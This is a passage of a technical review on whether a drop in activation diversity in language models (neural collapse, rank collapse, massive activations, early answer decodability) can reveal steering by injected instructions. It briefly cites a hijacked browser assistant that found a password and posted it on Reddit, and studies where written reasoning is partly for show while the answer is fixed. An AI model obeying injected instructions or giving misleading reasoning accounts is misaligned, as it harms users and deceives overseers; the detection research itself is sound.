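A fall in diversity can indicate steering only if unsteered models do not show the same fall. Wang measured an effective rank of 1.06 in an ordinary Qwen3-0.6B, which shows that they sometimes do. Researchers use the word "collapse" for at least three things. Activations for inputs of the same class can cluster around one point (neural collapse), the representations of a prompt's tokens can become nearly identical (rank collapse), and a single token's activation can grow so large that it accounts for nearly all the variance (a massive activation). These have different causes, and only some depend on the prompt's content.

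### Neural collapse

Neural collapse happens in the last layer of a classifier, a network that sorts its inputs into a fixed list of classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers of three designs on seven standard datasets, and kept going long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. They split the covariance of the last-layer activations into two parts,

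$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W$$

where $\Sigma_B$ describes how the class averages differ from each other and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations differ within a class. As training went on, $\Sigma_W$ shrank toward zero, so all the training pictures of cats ended up with nearly the same activation. The class averages moved to equal distances from their common centre, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two of the $C$ classes. Four classes would sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

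In a fully collapsed classifier with equally common classes, $C-1$ directions share the variance equally, so the effective rank is exactly $C-1$. For a ten-class problem, that is 9 in a layer with hundreds of entries. This severe loss of diversity happened without anyone manipulating the networks. It did no obvious harm, since the networks became more accurate on new images and more robust to adversarial noise during the same phase of training. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports no such collapse on test images in a standard network, and describes several settings where more collapse on the training images went with worse test performance.

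A language model is a kind of classifier, with one class for each possible next token. Full neural collapse would give the same last-layer activation to every context followed by "the". Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, argue that we should not expect this, because neural collapse normally requires few classes, equally common classes, unambiguous labels and training far past the point of zero error, and language modelling meets none of these conditions. They trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. Their widest model had 1,024 entries per activation, which is too few dimensions for that many classes to all be at equal angles to each other. Over half of the text sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continue with a comma, so the same context belongs to more than one class.

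They still found a partial trend. Within-class variation fell as the models grew and trained for longer, and it was lower in models that predicted better. Model size could explain both the lower variation and the better predictions, so they also compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. The link was weak among these copies, where within-class variation accounted for about 19% of the differences in validation loss (p = 0.0485).

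*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) measured how far 14 pretrained models are from collapse. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao ran them on Wikipedia text, took the activations at the second-to-last layer, and grouped them by the next token. A clustering algorithm then sorted the tokens into ten broad categories, which partly match parts of speech. The total variance splits exactly into three shares. In every model except GPT-2 XL, differences between contexts that come before the same token made up 79–91% of the variance, differences between tokens in the same category 4–13%, and differences between categories 4–12%. In GPT-2 XL, context made up 69% and categories 28%. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

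Under neural collapse, the share for context would be close to zero. Abrahao argues that it is large because the model stores information there, and proves a lower bound for the simplest case, a category with only two tokens, $a$ and $b$. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to $a$ over $b$ in some context, and $\bar q$ its average over contexts. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the choice and the context, which measures how much the context matters to the choice. The variance $D$ of the activations then satisfies

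$$D \;\geq\; \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\; I$$

where $R$ limits the distance between the two tokens' output vectors, which the model uses to turn an activation into probabilities.

The proof has three steps. First, if the context matters, $q$ must vary from one context to the next. Second, the model computes $q$ by applying a curve with a slope of at most 1/4 to a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the variance of the sum must be at least 16 times the variance of $q$. Third, the sum can vary only if the activations do. If $a$ and $b$ are equally common and the context almost determines the choice, $I$ is close to $\ln 2$ and the bound is about $2.77/R^2$. If the context makes no difference, $I$ and the bound are both zero.

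This gives the claim about steering some theoretical support. Suppose a hidden instruction makes an assistant write $a$ whatever the page contains. The choice no longer depends on the context, so the bound drops to zero and the activations could all collapse to one point. But they don't have to, because the model's weights have not changed and still extract a lot of information from each page that is irrelevant to choosing between $a$ and $b$. A harmless instruction to answer "yes" to everything would also reduce the bound to zero.

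The evidence also probably does not cover the whole 79–91%. The inequality held for the weighted sum in all 286 token pairs that Abrahao tested, but the median variance was 21 times the required minimum. Total variance had no consistent relation to the mutual information across categories. The differences between tokens of one category did correlate with it, with rank correlations of 0.58–0.85 when there were more than ten categories. So the direct evidence that variance stores information comes from a component with 4–13% of the total. It is reasonable to guess that the much larger component stores context for other purposes, since a model has to keep more information about a text than its next word.

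The shares also give a rough estimate of how much diversity activations lose when many prompts lead to the same output. If fifty prompts have the same next token, their last-token activations lose the variance between tokens and between categories, which adds up to 9–21% in most of the models. They would lose it whether the common output came from an injected instruction or from fifty questions whose answer is "Paris". The real loss could be larger, because Abrahao grouped contexts by the token that actually followed in the text, and contexts in which the model assigns a high probability to the same token may lie closer together.

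One popular sign of neural collapse in language models follows from arithmetic. If the centred averages of $K$ categories have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is $-1/(K-1)$ whatever the model has learned, because centred vectors add up to zero. Abrahao withdraws their own earlier results that relied on this figure.

### Rank collapse

Rank collapse concerns the token cloud of a single prompt. An attention head outputs weighted averages of tokens, and averages lie closer together than the things averaged. If many layers do this and nothing counteracts it, the tokens become identical. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved this for networks made of attention alone. They write the activations as

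$$X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + \operatorname{res}(X)$$

where $x$ is a vector that all tokens share and the remainder $\operatorname{res}(X)$ holds the differences between them. After $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the remainder satisfies

$$\|\operatorname{res}(X^L)\| \;\leq\; \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|\operatorname{res}(X)\|^{3^L}$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weights and $d_{qk}$ is the length of the vectors that a head compares to set its attention weights.

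Each layer roughly cubes the remainder. If the factor in brackets is 1 and the remainder starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. One power of the remainder comes from attention averaging the differences between tokens, and the other two come from the attention weights. Tokens receive different mixtures only if their attention scores differ in the right way, and that difference depends on a product of two remainders. Similar tokens therefore have similar attention weights, which speeds up the collapse.

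Centred statistics can miss this kind of collapse. If every token's activation moves halfway toward the average, the activations keep the same arrangement at half the scale, so their centred effective rank does not change. An uncentred statistic would typically fall, because the average makes up a larger part of every activation.

Ordinary models avoid rank collapse mainly because of the residual stream. Because layers only add to the running vector, the original differences between tokens remain part of the sum. Dong and colleagues tested this by running 32 passages from Wikipedia biographies through three models, BERT, Albert and XLNet. When they removed the residual connections, which carry the running vector past each layer, the differences between tokens quickly vanished in all three. In theory, MLPs should slow the collapse because they can enlarge small differences. They did not seem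 to help in this experiment, but Dong and colleagues warn that removing the residual connections gave the MLPs inputs unlike any from training.

Cirrincione (2026) disputes this account in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, arguing that residual connections almost always prevent rank collapse without help from MLPs, and that models need MLPs to create features that attention cannot build from its inputs. Layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size, leaves the rank unchanged. Cirrincione wrongly presents the MLP as the remedy proposed by Dong and colleagues, who had already called skip connections (another name for residual connections) crucial and described the effect of MLPs as less drastic.

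The theorem about residual connections is also weaker than it sounds. It holds for "almost every" input matrix of less than full rank, but such matrices have measure zero among all matrices, so read literally, the theorem allows every one of them to be an exception. The intended claim is presumably that a typical matrix of a given low rank gains rank, which is plausible. Fully collapsed activations are an exception, because residual connections prevent full collapse but cannot reverse it. If all tokens are identical, attention averages identical vectors and the MLP treats every token alike, so the tokens stay identical through any number of layers.

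The main limitation of Cirrincione's results for measuring diversity is that they concern exact rank. Per-token normalisation multiplies each activation by a nonzero number, which cannot change the matrix's exact rank, yet it raised the effective rank in Wang's model from 1.06 to 309. A guarantee about exact rank is therefore compatible with almost any effective rank. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) reviews a less restrictive result by Xinyi Wu and colleagues, who showed that attention combined with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from 1 to full.

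Residual connections and MLPs do not guarantee a high effective rank either. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) describes a stack of MLPs with residual connections, trained on artificial sequences in which dependence between tokens fades after about one step. In the trained network, the effective rank of 4,096 token activations fell by a factor of 8.4 from the first layer to the last, where it was close to 1. The network has no attention layers, so averaging by attention cannot be the cause. More likely, the network had little to represent beyond how often each token occurs, which suggests that low diversity can simply result from an easy task.

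Complete rank collapse is mostly a failure of training. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) examines it in 48-layer models with an older design, which normalises the running vector after each addition. Pre-Norm models, which normalise only the input to each layer, are less prone to it. *Force without transmission* (2026) produced collapsed Pre-Norm models for its experiments by gradually changing the strength of the residual connections in small networks of 12 and 24 layers. An injected instruction cannot change that setting. A fully collapsed model would also be useless to an attacker, because if all tokens have the same activation, the model can do no better than predict each token at its overall frequency in the training data. The hijacked browser assistant that looked up a password and posted it on Reddit was clearly not in this state.

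Milder collapse may be common. *ShiftRAG* (Ko, Jeong and Kim, 2026) reports low effective rank and strong alignment between tokens in the deep layers of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, without steering, and attributes this to repeated attention. The alignment fits that explanation, but a few tokens with very large activations could also account for the low effective rank.

### Massive activations and the mid-layer drop in entropy

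A massive activation lowers measured diversity in a much simpler way. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the normalisation step and the MLP together enlarge the first token's activation several hundred times. The residual stream then carries the enlarged activation through the later layers. Its length and direction are almost the same for inputs from quite different tasks, even though Qwen3-4B has no special start-of-text token and the first token can therefore be an ordinary word.

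Attention sinks appear in the next layer. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so even a head with nothing relevant to contribute has to put its weight somewhere. The first token works well for this because the head copies almost nothing from it, so the other tokens pass through nearly unchanged.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a massive activation forces matrix entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between token $i$ and the first token, and define the alignment

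$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

which is 0 if the other tokens are all at right angles to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the uncentred activations then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\geq\; M + \alpha R$$

The largest value of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all unit vectors $v$ is $\sigma_1^2$, so the value for any one unit vector is a lower bound on $\sigma_1^2$. When $v$ points along the first token, that token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.

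All the squared singular values add up to $M+R$. With $c = M/R$, the top direction therefore has a share of at least

$$p = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

and the entropy is highest if the other $r-1$ singular values divide the rest equally. This gives

$$H \;\leq\; -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the first activation is 99 units long while the others are 1 unit long and at right angles to it. Then $M$ is 9,801, $R$ is 99, $c$ is 99 and $\alpha$ is 0, so the top direction has at least 99% of the total energy. With 100 singular values, the three terms of the entropy bound are 0.010, 0.046 and 0.046, so the entropy is at most 0.102 and its exponential is at most about 1.11. The statistic would therefore stay close to 1, meaning one direction, even if the other 99 activations were all at right angles to each other, which is as diverse as they can be. Subtracting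 the mean barely changes this, because it removes only about 1% of $M$.

Real models follow this closely. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The first token's length rose by a factor of a thousand or more, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same layers. Layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9. Code, web prose and harder mathematics gave very similar results. In Pythia 410M, the bound was nearly exact through the middle layers, so the first token explains almost all of the drop there. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Evo, a model of DNA sequences, where the first token grows and the effective rank falls at layer 11.

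An ablation, which removes one part of a model to see what changes, supports the causal explanation. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The first token's activation then stayed at most twice as long as the others. Matrix entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate, the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell from 0.85–1.0 to 0.

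It is less clear how much diversity the ablation restored, because the text gives these entropies in bits while the plots label them as normalised. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to about 1.4 directions. If 0.5 instead means half of the maximum, it corresponds to 10 directions in a prompt of 100 tokens. On either reading, the unmodified model has little more than one direction.

The link between massive activations and attention sinks is looser. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention models in which sinks persisted after the ablation removed the compression. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) likewise describes earlier work in which a modified attention mechanism suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently, by shrinking the other tokens' activations instead of enlarging the first token's. Entropy drops in either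 case because the drop requires only the imbalance.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the drop as a phase of compression, in which the middle layers keep a few dominant directions and discard redundant detail. In roughly the last 15% of the layers, the lengths become more equal and the entropy recovers. Simple classifiers trained on the activations do best at 25–75% of the depth, which fits the idea that these layers hold a useful summary. But the theorem concerns the size of one token's activation and implies nothing about the variety of the others. In Wang's model, the normalised activations indicated that the other tokens were still varied at layer 14. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks protect against rank collapse by limiting how much the tokens mix. If they are right, measured diversity is lowest in the same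 layers where attention sinks help keep the tokens distinct.

### Which falls can depend on the prompt

A detector could account for a drop that is the same for every prompt by comparing each prompt with the usual value for its layer. The drop at the onset of the massive activation is of this kind. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the onset always comes at the same layer in a given model, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. In a model that reads from left to right, no token can affect an earlier one, so a hidden comment later in the prompt cannot change the first token's activation at any layer. If every prompt starts with the same special token, $M$ is the same for every prompt, and differences in matrix entropy between prompts can come only from the other tokens.

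These differences are hard to see when the first token is included. If the 99 short tokens in the example above are at right angles to each other, and some influence halves the number of directions they spread over, the exponential of matrix entropy falls only from 1.107 to 1.100. If the prompt instead gains another 99 such tokens, it rises to 1.224, a change about fifteen times as large. Leaving out the first token makes the loss easy to see, because the count of directions then falls from 99 to 49.5. Normalisation also makes it easier to see, but neither method removes the effect of prompt length.

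The strength of the attention sinks varies with the prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ranked 20,000 web texts by how much attention the first token received, and compared the texts at the two extremes. The sinks differed in the middle and last layers, while attention in the earliest layers was almost equally spread out for both groups. The researchers suggest that the model adjusts its sinks to the complexity of the prompt. The comparison doesn't establish this, because they selected the texts by sink strength, so the groups were bound to differ in it. It does show that sink strength can carry some information about a prompt, which might or might not include whether the prompt has hijacked the model.

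Last-token activations largely avoid the first-token problem because they usually include no massive activation. A fall in their diversity could be a real response to the input. It would suggest steering only if it were larger than the fall seen with unsteered prompts that produce the same outputs.

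## Whether low diversity means less deliberation

Even after correcting for massive activations and prompt length, a detector might find prompts whose activations spread over unusually few directions. This would support the claim about steering only if low diversity meant that the model was deliberating less. Researchers can study this link in models that nobody is manipulating, but so far they have mostly compared diversity with uncertainty or accuracy. Neither measures whether a model keeps several answers open and chooses among them based on the evidence.

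### Dimension and surprisal

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before reading it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 1/1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9. For a prompt with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the average is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* compares average surprisal with the intrinsic dimension of the token cloud, using the same 2,244 texts as its shuffling experiment. At each layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, the researchers correlated average surprisal with the logarithm of the dimension, estimated with GRIDE. The correlation was positive in all four models from the early layers on, with every p-value below 0.01. With so many texts, a correlation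 of 0.06 would pass that threshold, so the p-values are little evidence that the correlation is strong, as the paper describes it. Two other estimators gave the same pattern in Llama.

The paper explains the correlation in three steps. First, a linear map turns each last-layer activation into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. This map barely changes the geometry, and in Llama the log dimensions before and after it have a correlation of 0.98. Second, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Texts whose logits had a higher dimension also had a higher average next-token entropy, with a correlation of 0.6. Third, entropy is the expected surprisal under the model's probabilities, so if those probabilities are accurate, average entropy and average surprisal nearly match over a thousand tokens.

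The second step needs the most support, and the paper offers a toy case. If the probabilities of $D$ tokens are drawn uniformly from all the ways of dividing up a total of one, the expected entropy is

$$\langle S\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{1}{k} - 1 \;\approx\; \ln D - 0.42$$

This gives 1.93 for ten tokens and 4.19 for a hundred, so entropy grows with the logarithm of $D$. But $D$ here is the number of tokens that share the probability, and more candidates naturally mean more uncertainty. In a real model, the intrinsic dimension and the number of candidates can differ. Doubling every logit leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged, because GRIDE uses only ratios of distances, but it makes the probabilities more uneven and lowers the entropy. The correlation therefore cannot follow from softmax alone and must depend on the logits that trained models happen to produce. The paper acknowledges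 that the toy relation might not hold in general.

The paper notes that the dimension of the early layers correlates with that of the last layer at more than 0.6. This is not conclusive, because if A correlates with B at 0.6 and B correlates with C at 0.6, A and C can still be uncorrelated. A simpler possible explanation is that varied, unpredictable text directly raises both the dimension and the surprisal.

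Even at face value, the result links dimension to uncertainty about the next word of the prompt, which has little to do with deliberation. Almost every digit in a list of phone numbers has high surprisal, but the list contains nothing to decide. A hard ethical question in plain English may be easy to predict word by word, since the difficulty lies in answering it. Shuffling a text until it is incoherent raises the dimension of its token cloud but leaves no question to deliberate about, so high diversity is not sufficient for deliberation.

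Uncertainty also doesn't necessarily make a model reason better. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, edited the activations of three models at the few tokens in a mathematical solution where next-token entropy was high. Each edit moved the activation toward states that a small trained network associated with confidence. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of model and test set, by at most 1.1 points, while reversed or random edits of the same size did not raise average accuracy. On 5,000 problems, the edits corrected 134 of one model's wrong answers and made 86 of its right answers wrong. This is causal evidence, though the effect is small. If the hesitation at those tokens had been valuable deliberation, pushing the model toward confidence should have lowered its accuracy.

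### Diversity while a model reasons

A better test would use the activations a model produces while it works on a problem. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computes the effective rank of the activations along a single written response and treats it as a measure of exploration. It also tracks the rank's velocity, which is how fast the rank changes as the response gets longer, and its acceleration, which is how fast the velocity changes. If the effective rank is 10, 14 and 17 after successive stretches of text, the velocity is 4 and then 3, and the acceleration is −1 (ignoring some smoothing).

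The results only partly support the idea that a high rank means good reasoning. According to the project page for *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a high rank sometimes accompanies errors, while the rank's acceleration consistently separates correct responses from incorrect ones. Across a whole dataset, effective rank rose with the validation score during training, but this is a correlation between two quantities that both change as a model trains.

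The team also added a bonus based on rank and velocity to the training signal, using acceleration to set the balance between the two. This raised accuracy by up to 21.4 points on questions from the 2024 Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam. The experiment does not isolate the contribution of rank, and higher accuracy does not show that the model deliberates more.

Length could also account for some of these findings, because a longer response has more activations, which allows a higher rank. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that length strongly affects the geometry of the path that activations take during reasoning, and that comparisons between easy and hard problems are misleading unless they correct for it. After the correction, harder programming problems were associated with more direct paths in models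 trained to reason than in comparable models without that training. A perfectly straight path has an effective rank of 1, so if anything this suggests that some effortful reasoning is less spread out. However, directness and rank are different statistics, and the pattern was clearest for code and weaker elsewhere. The result is still consistent with *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, which reports a collapse onto few dimensions during ordinary reasoning.

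The strongest evidence for a link between diversity and deliberation comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that tends to have a recognisable meaning. One feature was active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They added its vector to layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, it had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is $(30-25+3)\times 4$.

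Adding the vector raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model checked its results and backtracked more often, and its activations became more diverse by two measures. After controlling for the problem and the length of the solution, about 316 more personality-related features and about 391 more expertise-related features were active somewhere in the solution. The entropy of the features' activity also rose, by 0.26 for personality-related features and 0.10 for expertise-related ones. Subtracting the vector made the model check and backtrack less but reduced accuracy only to 23.8%.

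The vector certainly caused these changes, since the researchers compared the same problems with and without it. But they manipulated the feature, not diversity itself, so the higher diversity might be a by-product of a more conversational style. To test whether diversity helps, researchers would have to raise it without also making the model talk to itself. It is also unclear whether effective rank would have increased. The dictionary has 32,768 features in a 4,096-dimensional space, so hundreds more features can become active without adding nearly as many directions.

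Adding a fixed vector raised diversity, which fits poorly with the claim that reduced diversity is a sign of steering. However, the vector did not push the model toward any particular answer, so this was not steering in the full sense.

Kim and colleagues also used a language model to judge the written reasoning on 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1 was about 21 percentage points more likely to shift perspective than DeepSeek-V3, a model built from the same base without the reasoning training. Such text can be misleading as evidence of deliberation. On a history question that mostly required recall, Boppana and colleagues observed DeepSeek-R1 go through all four options three times, although their probe predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start.

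### How early the answer can be read from the activations

If a model is still deciding, its eventual answer should be hard to predict from its activations. Decodability is therefore a more direct measure of deliberation than rank, although it also has problems.

Boppana and colleagues predicted a model's final answer at each point in its reasoning in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations, cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once, and gave the text so far to another language model, called a monitor. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the text in between is probably for show. The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the two accuracies grew over the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU, a test that relies heavily on recall, and only 0.012 on the graduate-level science questions of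 GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning seems to have been for show even on the hard questions.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer started at 90% or more and never fell below that. These were easy problems that the model had in effect solved before it wrote anything. A detector that looked for missing deliberation would therefore have raised a false alarm on 41% of the responses. False alarms might become more common as models improve, because the answer was decodable earlier in larger models of the same family. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on the same test.

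Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used both decoding and a causal test. They gave five models four kinds of yes-or-no question and recorded the activation just before the written reasoning began. Their probe was the difference between the average activation before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and at least 0.993 for judging whether social behaviour is acceptable, but between 0.688 and 0.878 for logical deduction.

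They then added the probe's direction to the activations during the reasoning. This flipped answers more often than adding random orthogonal vectors of the same length, so the direction influences the answer as well as predicting it. In a separate test on a reasoning model, neither kind of vector flipped many answers. Cox and colleagues take this result as corroboration, but it also suggests that the early answer matters less in models trained to reason.

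They interpret the lower AUC on logic as a sign that models work out those answers during the written reasoning, which also improves accuracy most on that task. The comparison between tasks supports this. A comparison of the five models on the logic task alone does not:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 |
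| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, yet its answer was the easiest to predict beforehand. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answer was the hardest to predict. Perhaps the 2B model, the weaker of the two, was partly guessing, and no probe can predict a guess that depends on random sampling. When a probe cannot predict an answer early, the reason may therefore be deliberation or just noise.

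The opposite inference is also unsafe, because an early activation can show which answer a model is leaning toward while that answer may still change. On the anachronism questions, the probes were almost perfect. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model switched its answer more than half the time.

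The result also depends on when the activation is read. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict from a model's activation, before any reasoning, whether it would use a tool, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC then dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. They attribute the drop to uncertainty introduced by the reasoning, which would be consistent with the model reconsidering its decision. But their probes read one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes performed near chance on DeepSeek-R1 and that only probes that pooled many tokens worked. Some of the drop could therefore come from reading a token that does not carry the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues also showed that the early signal has a causal effect on the decision. Adding or subtracting it flipped up to 79% of decisions in one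 setting, while a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

Several studies instead predict whether the final answer will be correct. *ChainSearch* (2026) finds that these predictions are better than chance early in the reasoning and improve later, after a small initial dip. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) finds that right and wrong solutions follow similar paths at first and diverge late, and it predicts correctness partway through with an AUC of up to 0.87. Late divergence is consistent with the outcome staying open for some time, but it could also occur if the model were committed to an answer from the start and signs that the answer was wrong appeared only later.

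Activations can also contain a better answer than the one the model writes. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes copying the activation of a single reasoning token into a run where the model had to answer the same arithmetic question directly. This often produced the right answer, even when the original written solution was wrong. A count of directions would not reveal that the model had failed to use this information, because the count does not depend on which of the represented answers the model writes.

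### Errors in monkeys and in models

There is a precedent in neuroscience for linking a loss of dimensions to worse thinking. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in memory and planning. Monkeys saw two objects in sequence and later had to recognise or reproduce the sequence. The dimensionality of the neural activity was lower when they made errors, although the objects' identities could still be decoded from it.

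A smaller version of the task shows why dimensions might matter. Suppose there are two objects, A and B, and two tasks, recognising and reproducing, which makes four conditions. If every neuron just adds a response to the object and a response to the task, the four patterns of activity form a parallelogram, which has two dimensions. No straight cut can then separate "A when recognising or B when reproducing" from the other two conditions. If some neurons also respond to a particular combination of object and task, the four patterns no longer lie in a plane. They then have three dimensions, and a straight cut can separate any group of conditions from the rest. This lets later neurons that only add up their inputs respond to whichever group of conditions the task requires.

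This reasoning should carry over to language models, which also use weighted sums to read much of their information from activations. Low dimensionality could mean that a model still represents each fact but has lost some of the combinations of facts it needs. The comparison has to be across matched conditions, though, so it is closer to last-token activations over many prompts than to one prompt's token cloud. The monkey study is also correlational, and it concerns memory errors. An error need not come from a lack of deliberation, let alone from manipulation, since the monkey might not have been paying attention.

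Evidence from language models suggests that diversity could even be higher when a model makes errors. *From Stories to Features* (2026) tracks features associated with uncertainty as Qwen3-8B reasons through 198 science questions and 500 mathematics problems. Correct reasoning became sharply more confident near the end, while incorrect reasoning stayed uncertain. If dimension rises with uncertainty here, as it does in prompts, it should be lower when the model is right. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports that making half of the training solutions incorrect raised intrinsic dimension by a factor of over 500 for one style of solution and about 125 for another. Intrinsic dimension here is the number of parameters training has to adjust to learn the task, so this result doesn't show that errors make activations spread further.

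Confident errors may be different. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) proposes that a model can be stably and confidently wrong because its activations have been compressed into a region of low effective rank, losing the distinctions that would reveal the error. The claim about steering predicts something similar for a manipulated model. Okutomi presents compression as one of several possible mechanisms and states that the results do not establish it.

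Okutomi tested whether confident errors are fragile. The experiment added slight random noise to the input of three open models and measured how far the last token's activation moved. At the final layer, it moved 2.2%, 6.1% and 0.4% more for confidently wrong items than for confidently correct ones. In two models the difference was reliably within 10%, and in the third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the result was inconclusive. Confident errors therefore do not seem to be much easier to dislodge than confident correct answers. But the test provides no evidence about rank, because activations could move the same distance along one direction or a thousand.

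The three open models may also not have made these errors themselves. Okutomi collected the recorded answers from another model, GPT-4.1 mini. If those answers determined which items counted as confidently wrong, the three open models might have answered many of those items correctly.

A direct test would compare the effective rank of last-token activations for a model's own confident errors and its own confident correct answers, on similar questions. The groups would have to be the same size, because a smaller group looks more compressed even when the true rank is the same. In Okutomi's data, about 112 of 532 forced answers were confidently wrong and about 340 were correct. If both groups had a true participation ratio of 100 and vectors of 4,096 entries, the formula of Chun and colleagues predicts measured values of about 52 for the errors and 76 for the correct answers.

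## What an added steering vector does to rank and entropy

A steering vector is the easiest kind of steering to analyse, because simple algebra gives its effect on diversity at the layer where it is added. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change their spread. Any change in measured diversity at that layer therefore comes from how researchers prepare the activations or which ones they include.

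### The effect at the layer of injection

Let the activations $x_1,\dots,x_N$ at one layer have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Steering replaces each $x_i$ with $x_i+s$, where $s=\alpha v$ is the steering vector at its chosen strength. The mean moves to $\mu+s$, so

$$(x_i+s)-(\mu+s)=x_i-\mu$$

Adding the steering vector leaves every centred activation unchanged, so the covariance, effective rank, participation ratio and centred RankMe do not change. TwoNN and GRIDE also stay the same because they depend only on distances between activations.

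Uncentred statistics depend on the second moment, which is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$. It equals $\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top$ before steering and

$$M'=\Sigma+(\mu+s)(\mu+s)^\top$$

afterwards. If the mean is zero, steering adds $ss^\top$, a matrix of rank one. Take the cloud with variances 4, 2 and 1, centre it at the origin, and add a vector of squared length 93 at right angles to all three directions. The eigenvalues of $M'$ are 93, 4, 2 and 1. The effective rank computed from them is 1.38, while the centred effective rank is still 2.60. RankMe in its original uncentred form falls less, from 2.89 to 2.60.

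The uncentred effective rank can also rise. A vector of squared length 8 in the same direction raises it from 2.60 to 3.12. A vector that cancelled a large mean would raise it too, from 1.16 to 2.60 for the earlier cloud centred 10 units from the origin.

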